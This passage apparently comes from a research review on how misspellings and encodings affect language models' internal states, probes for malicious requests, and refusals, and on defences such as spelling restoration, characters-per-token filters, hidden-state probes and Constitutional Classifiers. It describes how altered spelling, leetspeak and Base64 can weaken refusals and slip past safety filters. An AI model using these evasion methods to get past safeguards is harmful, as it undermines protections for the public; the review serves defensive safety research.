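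The rotation showed no consistent trend with depth. If the network gradually converted the altered word's state into the clean one, the rotation should shrink from layer to layer. But David and colleagues measured only four layers per model, starting with layer 8 of 32 in Llama. Much of the merging of fragments happens before that, so they may have missed an early drop.

It is also unclear whether 50° is a large angle. David and colleagues compare their angles with 34.6°, the typical angle between unrelated prompts, but they measured that at the end of the user's message, where every prompt has the same closing token and the states are naturally alike. The right comparison would be the angle between two unrelated words at the same place in a text, which they don't report. Their choice of typos also matters, because a misspelling that stays a single token is often another word, like the "weak"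 for "week" that misled several of Altıntaş and colleagues' models. The network may then be less likely to correct it.

The effect faded quickly over the following text. In all three models, at the deepest layer measured, the change about ten tokens after the typo was less than 15% of the change at the typo. Each later position starts from the embedding of its own token, which is the same with or without the typo, and attention mixes in information from many positions besides the altered one. The effects of two typos added up, and the change after the second was nearly twice that from one typo alone.

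This fading doesn't necessarily mean the model repaired the word. Replacing "France" with "Japan" changes the meaning, but its effect on the hidden states might also shrink with distance. David and colleagues didn't test a change of meaning for comparison, so their curve may mostly describe how strongly any one word affects the states after it.

This finding is also compatible with the Korean results. Lee and Lee altered many syllables per question, and the effects of several typos accumulate. They also trained their probe to detect typos, and such a probe can detect a small shift if the shift is consistent.

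### A probe for malicious requests

A trace of a misspelling that is harmless to the model can still disturb a probe trained for another purpose. David and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate malicious messages, such as attempts to override a system's instructions, from harmless ones. They used 168,440 texts from 29 datasets, and the probe read only the layer 31 hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message.

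They then made an average of 3.3 small changes near the end of each test message. These included neighbouring-key typos in the last word and an earlier word, a stray capital letter, and altered final punctuation.

| Measure | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Malicious messages detected at 5% false alarms | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Malicious messages detected at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 85.4% |

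At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe misses 26 of every 1,000 malicious messages when they are clean and 146 when they contain typos. This difference is hard to see in the AUROC, which is computed over every pair of a malicious and a harmless message, because nearly all pairs stay in the right order. If a malicious message drops from scoring above 99.9% of harmless messages to scoring above 98%, it is still ranked correctly in almost every pair, but it no longer triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold would catch it again but cause more false alarms.

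The linear probe lost detection because of the position it reads, not because it is too simple. A small neural network reading the same position lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the linear probe. Probes that read more of the message did much better when the typos were near the end. The table shows the change in detection at 1% false alarms, in percentage points, for typos near the end and for neighbouring-key typos in every second word.

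| What the probe reads | Typos near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| End of the message only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, equal weight | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, strongest signals only | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging over positions reduces the effect of typos when few positions are affected. If typos strongly disturb 3 of 100 positions, the average moves by about 3% of the disturbance at each of those positions. If they disturb 50 positions in the same direction, it moves by 50%. A probe that weights positions unequally can still rely on the less disturbed ones, but when every second word has a typo, every position is close to a typo.

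The large loss from equal weighting is also some evidence that typos cause shifts in a common direction, because shifts in random directions would mostly cancel out in an average. This fits the Korean probe's success on unseen kinds of error. David and colleagues leave the question of a common direction to future work.

Their other repair moves the single position that the probe reads away from the typos. They append a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the user's message, read the hidden state at its end, and then discard the added text so that it doesn't affect the model's answer. With a probe retrained for this position, the edits near the end of the message lowered the probe's score by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 points when they kept the original position and trained on messages with typos. They don't report testing the added text on messages with typos in every second word, where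 distance from the last typo would help less because the effects of many typos accumulate.

These repairs also look weaker on unfamiliar data. On datasets that David and colleagues left out of training, the original probe detected only 38.9% of malicious messages at a 1% false-alarm rate, even without typos. The added text raised this to 47.2%, but typos then lowered detection by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 points for the original probe.

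### Did the models still understand the requests?

The argument that typos mislead the probe but not the model depends on the model still understanding the message. To check this, David and colleagues collected responses from the three models to 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts, with and without each kind of typo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each pair of responses but refused to judge those for one prompt about biosecurity, which left 594 pairs.

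The judge found that the model had understood the altered prompt as the same request in 94.6% of pairs, but rated the responses equivalent in only 76.6%. With typos near the end, equivalence ranged from 82% to 96% depending on the model and type of prompt. With typos in every second word, it ranged from 50% to 76%. Heavy typos therefore changed the answers quite often, even when the judge thought the model had understood the request. The 94.6% may be somewhat too high for harmful prompts, because a stock refusal reveals little about what the model understood.

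On the harmful prompts, the decision whether to refuse changed in 27 of 294 pairs (9.2%). The model became more cautious in 12 of these and more willing to comply in 15. The paper describes the changes towards compliance as concentrated among prompts with typos in every second word, at 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen. But these percentages would amount to about 22 cases, more than the 15 changes towards compliance, so they probably include changes in both directions.

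### Similar and rotated at the same time

A rotation of about 50° at every depth conflicts less than it seems to with Wei and colleagues' finding that lightly scrambled words come to resemble the clean word almost perfectly. Wei and colleagues measured resemblance with SemRecScore, their version of cosine similarity, and much of the conflict disappears when both results are in the same units.

| | Wei and colleagues | David and colleagues |
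|---|---|---|
| Edit | inner letters rearranged | one letter replaced |
| Words | ten letters or more | words of ordinary prompts |
| Tokens | one for the clean word, usually several for the altered one | same number for both |
| Position compared | clean word's token and altered word's last token | the altered token in both texts |
| Layers | all, with similarity generally rising | four per model, with no trend |
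| Cosine similarity | about 0.7 to 0.8 (light), 0.5 (full) | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| Angle | about 37° to 46° (light), 60° (full) | 43° to 56° |

The figures for light scrambling are estimates, because Wei and colleagues describe it inconsistently. If the estimates are right, a neighbouring-key typo disturbs the state somewhat more than light scrambling does, but less than full scrambling. This is plausible, because light scrambling keeps all the letters of a long word, while a wrong letter in a short word can leave several possible intended words.

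The trends with depth also differ, probably because of where each study measures similarity. Wei and colleagues start from the embeddings, where similarity has a lot of room to rise, while David and colleagues start after the early layers and compare tokens in matching positions. If a word has several tokens, the altered one may come before the end of the word, when the model can't yet have recovered the whole word.

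Neither study has a baseline for unrelated words, so a similarity of 0.7 could mean a nearly complete recovery or a rather poor one.

### Meaning and spelling in one vector

Altering a word's spelling can rotate its state a long way without removing any of the word's meaning. Suppose the states for the clean and altered words each combine a shared meaning component with their own spelling component, which is three quarters as long. If all three components are perpendicular, the two states are about 50° apart. A probe that measures only the meaning component gives the same value for both states, so distinguishing them requires a probe that measures spelling.

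Models seem to store a word's literal tokens and its meaning in separable form. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of attention heads that copy earlier text, one copying literal tokens and the other copying the meaning of whole words. When the researchers switched off 32 of the literal heads in Llama-2-7b and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased, turning "in many cases" into "many times". Switching off the meaning heads harmed translation and the naming of synonyms, but not word-for-word copying.

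However, literal heads tend to attend to the next token to be copied, while meaning heads tend to attend to the end of the next word. The separation between the two kinds of head therefore doesn't show that the state at any one position contains both kinds of information.

More direct evidence comes from Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They took the hidden state at a word's last token and multiplied it by a matrix that they built from the heads' own weights:

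L = Σ O V

The sum covers 80 heads of one kind. For each head, V determines what it picks up from a state and O determines how it writes this elsewhere, so L extracts what those heads would normally copy. With the matrix from the meaning heads, the result of "Athens − Greece + China" was nearest to "Beijing", and such calculations succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unmodified states. The matrix from the literal heads worked better for many changes of form, such as "coding − code + dance", which gives "dancing". Both matrices worked equally well when reduced to 256 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so neither kind of information requires the whole vector.

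These experiments used only correctly spelled words. If altered words work the same way, the state for "youneg" should be close to the state for "young" after the first transformation and further from it after the second.

A trace of the misspelling could remain even though, in Feucht and colleagues' earlier work on token erasure, probes could no longer identify a word's fragments at its last token by about the tenth layer. Nikolaou and colleagues' reconstructions show that the exact tokens remain recoverable from the states as a whole. A general sign of misspelling is also much less detailed than the identity of each fragment, so it could survive when the details are hard to read. Even if the last position lost the fragments entirely, attention could still retrieve them from the earlier positions.

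Keeping such a sign can help a language model predict the next token, because a text with one typo is likely to contain more. The base models that Zheng and colleagues tested responded to oddly split prompts with similarly broken text, which suggests that they use the form of their input.

In one of David and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the capital of "Crance" and replied, "I think you meant 'France.' The capital of France is Paris." It needed the intended country to answer the question and the misspelling to correct it. It may have held both in a single state, or it may have gone back to the tokens of "Crance" when it wrote the correction.

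## Why altered spelling can weaken refusals, and what defends against it

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Many also use a separate classifier, called a guard or filter, to screen requests before the model answers them. Altered spelling can weaken either safeguard if the model recovers the meaning of the text more reliably than the safeguard does.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called one form of this problem mismatched generalization. A model learns to read from a large and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it may understand unusual text that its refusal training doesn't cover. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which classifies ways of getting around safeguards, includes misspellings and character substitutions in this category.

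In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't follow requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. GPT-4 could, and this greater capability made it more vulnerable, because it sometimes complied with Base64 requests that it refused in plain English. Leetspeak by itself made little difference. GPT-4 complied with 3 of 32 harmful requests in leetspeak and 1 in normal spelling, and Claude v1.3 complied with none.

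These models are out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt concluded that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem by itself, and that a safeguard has to be about as capable as the model it protects, which they call safety-capability parity.

### Recovering a word and refusing are separate steps

When a harmful request contains an altered key word, the model may recover the word and refuse as usual. It may instead recover the word but refuse less reliably, which is the dangerous case. If it fails to recover the word, it can't give much harmful help.

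A low rate of harmful answers can therefore come from good safeguards or from a failure to understand the request. *BanglaShield* (2026) tested models on Bangla requests, including some written in Latin letters. Two models, Command A+ and TigerLLM, rarely helped with harmful requests in Latin letters. But they also responded appropriately to only 25.2% and 32.8% of offensive prompts that called for a safe, useful reply. This suggests that they failed to understand the text rather than recognised the harm.

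Harmless questions in the same altered spelling can separate the two explanations. If the model answers them as well as it answers normally spelled ones, it can read the altered text, and any change in its refusals must have another cause.

### What might weaken refusal inside the model

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found that altering key words can lower a model's tendency to refuse while the text stays readable. They measured this tendency just before the model writes the first word of its answer:

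F = average score of refusing openings − average score of agreeing openings

The openings are words such as "Sorry" and "Sure", and the scores are the model's scores for the next token. A positive F predicts a refusal. If F falls from 5 to 2, the model will probably still refuse, so a weaker tendency to refuse doesn't always change the answer.

In Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues traced the drop to 50 neurons in the last fifth of the network. Resetting these neurons to their values for the clean request raised F to slightly above its original level. This shows that the effect reaches these neurons, but not where it starts. They may respond less because the network never recovered the word, or because it recovered the word in a form that doesn't trigger them. The researchers also chose the neurons partly by how much the altered spelling changed their values, so some of the restoration is a result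 of how they were selected.

F also reflects how a response begins more than whether it gives harmful help. When the researchers switched off the 50 neurons, most responses to 520 harmful prompts changed in form, often from a stock refusal to a warning about the harm, but only 3 gave harmful help. In a smaller test in the same paper, the researchers counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance, so the result seems to depend heavily on what counts as compliance.

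There are at least four ways a model could recover a word and still refuse less reliably. All four are hypotheses, and the table gives a result that would support each one.

| Hypothesis | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Recovery comes too late for the components that trigger refusal | copying the recovered state from a later layer into an earlier one restores refusal |
| Recovery is too weak | strengthening the clean word's direction in the hidden state, at the same layer and position, restores refusal |
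| The word forms at a different token position | copying the recovered state to the position those components read restores refusal |
| Recovery is complete, but refusal depends on the clean token itself | the altered word's state works normally in other tasks, but refusal stays weak |

The first hypothesis fits Yang and colleagues' evidence that models rely mainly on words they recover early. The last one could be tested with Tsuji and colleagues' control, which is a correctly spelled word split into as many tokens as the misspelling. This would help show whether the missing token or the wrong letters weaken refusal. The trace that a misspelling leaves disturbed David and colleagues' probe for malicious requests, and it might also weaken refusal.

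These experiments don't need harmful text. For example, researchers could train a small model to refuse gardening questions, then study how it responds to misspelled plant names. The causes may still differ between models. Switching off the 50 highest-ranked neurons lowered F by 61% in Qwen3-4B and 39% in Llama-3.2-3B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B.

### Restoring the spelling before a filter reads the text

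The most direct defence is to undo the alteration. *Baszta* (2026) describes a small Polish classifier that sorts text into five harmful categories, including hate and crime. Before classification, a program replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, removes spaces inserted within words, shortens runs of repeated characters and turns leetspeak back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

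The test used 520 harmful prompts in six altered versions. The table shows the percentage of the classifier's category decisions that differed from its decisions on the clean prompts.

| Alteration | Without restoration | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 5.5% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
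| Several at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Restoration removed about two thirds of the changes and required no extra training. The program deliberately doesn't restore missing accents, so those results are the same in both columns. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because the program reversed alterations that its own makers had applied. Ordinary typos are also harder to undo, because a table can map a Cyrillic "а" to a Latin "a", but correcting "youneg" to "young" requires a dictionary and some knowledge of the context.

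This test can't measure false alarms, because the set contains no safe text. This is a serious gap because the classifier flagged every safe text as crime when the developers tuned its thresholds on the same kind of harmful prompts. For the test above, they retuned it on a mixture of safe and harmful text. At the new thresholds, it flagged 5.5% of safe text from a similar source, but 35.7% of the harmless prompts in a machine-translated benchmark. These rates are for the classifier alone, so the effect of restoration on them is unknown.

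Restoration can also damage correct text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, uses a similar cleaning step that removes accents and invisible formatting characters. But accents distinguish words in many languages, and normal Persian spelling uses an invisible character. Replacing Cyrillic look-alikes would garble ordinary Russian, and replacing digits with letters in code could change a variable's name. A safer design would give the cleaned copy only to the filter and the original to the model, so a bad correction could cause a false alarm but not a wrong answer. The filter could also check both versions, but it would have to run twice.

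### Flagging text with too few characters per token

A filter can also look for signs of alteration without trying to read the text. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use the fact that tokenizers break unfamiliar strings into short pieces. They compute

characters per token = total characters / number of tokens

and flag a text if the result is below a threshold. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits 613 characters of a famous speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher, the same passage becomes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The check costs almost nothing, because the model needs the tokens anyway.

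They tested it on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, including a heavy form of leetspeak that replaces nine letters wherever they occur. The last column is calculated from the accuracy, assuming the worst case for normal users, in which every error is a false alarm.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy, leetspeak against normal text | Normal prompts flagged, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
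| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% | about 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% | about 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% | about 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% | about 1.2% |

The worst case is probably close to the truth, because each tokenizer gives the same accuracy for leetspeak, the Caesar cipher, Base64 and binary code. This would happen if the filter caught all the encoded text and its only errors were wrongly flagging the same normal prompts each time.

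A false-positive rate of 0.8% matters when few prompts are encoded. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is encoded, 100,000 prompts include 100 encoded ones. The filter would flag those and about 800 normal ones, so eight out of nine flags would be false alarms. The filter is therefore more useful for sending prompts to a closer check than for refusing them outright.

Zychlinski and Kainan report no test on ordinary typos, but the formula allows a rough estimate. A sentence of 100 characters and 20 tokens has 5 characters per token. If a typo adds three tokens, the figure falls to 4.3, still well above every threshold. Occasional typos should therefore cause few false alarms, but the filter would also miss a request with only a few altered words.

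To find altered passages inside normal text, they propose applying the threshold to short stretches, such as five tokens at a time. This makes ordinary typos a bigger problem. "Develpoment" is four tokens in Llama2-7B, so it has 2.75 characters per token, about the same as the thresholds in the table. They give an example of the method but no false-alarm rate.

They also report no tests on code, which is full of brackets, short names and numbers. If a tokenizer separates every digit, a number has one character per token, so a table of numbers could look like encoded text.

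The filter fails on Chinese and Arabic, where normal text also has few characters per token. The proposed solution is to run a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which often splits a single Chinese character into several meaningless tokens. Converting these tokens back to text one at a time produces more characters than the original had, while text in Latin letters keeps the same length. The filter can use this difference to recognise and exempt Chinese and Arabic, but it then no longer checks whether text in those languages has been altered.

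### Using the chat model's own reading of the text

A filter can read altered spelling as well as the chat model does if it uses the same model. In the simplest version, the model classifies each request before answering it. Being able to read the request may be necessary for a good filter, but it isn't enough. In *BanglaShield*, classifying requests first lowered the rate of harmful answers by only about 5 percentage points, and the models still complied with about 30% of harmful requests.

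Another version trains a probe on the hidden states that the model computes anyway. If the model has recovered a word, the probe may be able to detect it whatever the spelling. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system at Anthropic, which guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their probe reads all layers at once. In training, it averages its score over 16 tokens:

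score(t) = (1/16) Σ [w · h(t − k) + b], for k = 0 to 15

Here h(t − k) combines the hidden states from every layer at one position, and w and b are learned. Using every layer and averaging over positions could both help with altered spelling. Words become readable at different layers, so a probe that uses every layer is less likely to miss one. Averaging makes the score less dependent on any single disturbed position, as it did in David and colleagues' tests.

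The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The system also checks the model's answer as it is written, which helps with altered spelling because an answer in normal spelling can reveal what a disguised request was about.

The table compares four versions of the system. People tried to break each one, and the third column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

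| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

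The saving in computation is large and well supported. There were too few weaknesses to show that the last system is more secure than the two before it. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or two weaknesses, and they actually produced one.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them. Real traffic includes typos, other languages and code, and the rate for any one of these could be much higher than the average. In an earlier comparison, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The attacks covered many methods, so the results don't show how well the system handles altered spelling in particular.

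*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) describes a method that uses hidden states to find the layers where a prompt most resembles known attempts to get around safeguards, then skips those layers. On a Llama model with its safety training removed, this blocked 78% of such attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Disrupting the other 6% would be a serious drawback for a public chatbot. The test also wasn't specific to altered spelling.

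### Training safeguards on altered text

An obvious remedy for mismatched generalization is to include altered text in safety training. Anthropic did something similar with its earlier classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated harmful and harmless examples from a written set of rules, then varied them by translation, paraphrase and known methods of disguise. In an automated test, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, including some that used new methods, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the system by 23.7%.

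The harmless training examples need misspellings too. If only the harmful examples contain them, a classifier can learn to treat misspelling as a sign of harm, and then flag people who type carelessly or write in a second language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter from Astroware AI, addresses the same problem for languages. Its training data include both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages, so the language alone doesn't indicate harm. Each harmful topic also has a harmless counterpart with similar vocabulary.

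On seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger model flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because benchmarks contain many more borderline prompts than real traffic does. The benchmark rates are also averages over all kinds of prompts, and the rates for misspelled ones could be quite different.

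Training on one kind of alteration may not protect against another. The training data for *Baszta* included look-alike characters, leetspeak and missing accents, which changed between 2.6% and 7.1% of the classifier's decisions in the test above. It didn't include inserted spaces or repeated characters, which changed 10.0% and 14.6%. Some of the difference may be because these two alterations disrupt the text more.

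Even for leetspeak, restoring the spelling reduced the changes further, from 7.1% to 2.4%, so training and restoration can work together. But *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that cleaning the training text removed the altered examples the detector needed to learn from, which can undo the benefit. In that paper, cleaning text only when the detector was in use was an effective defence.
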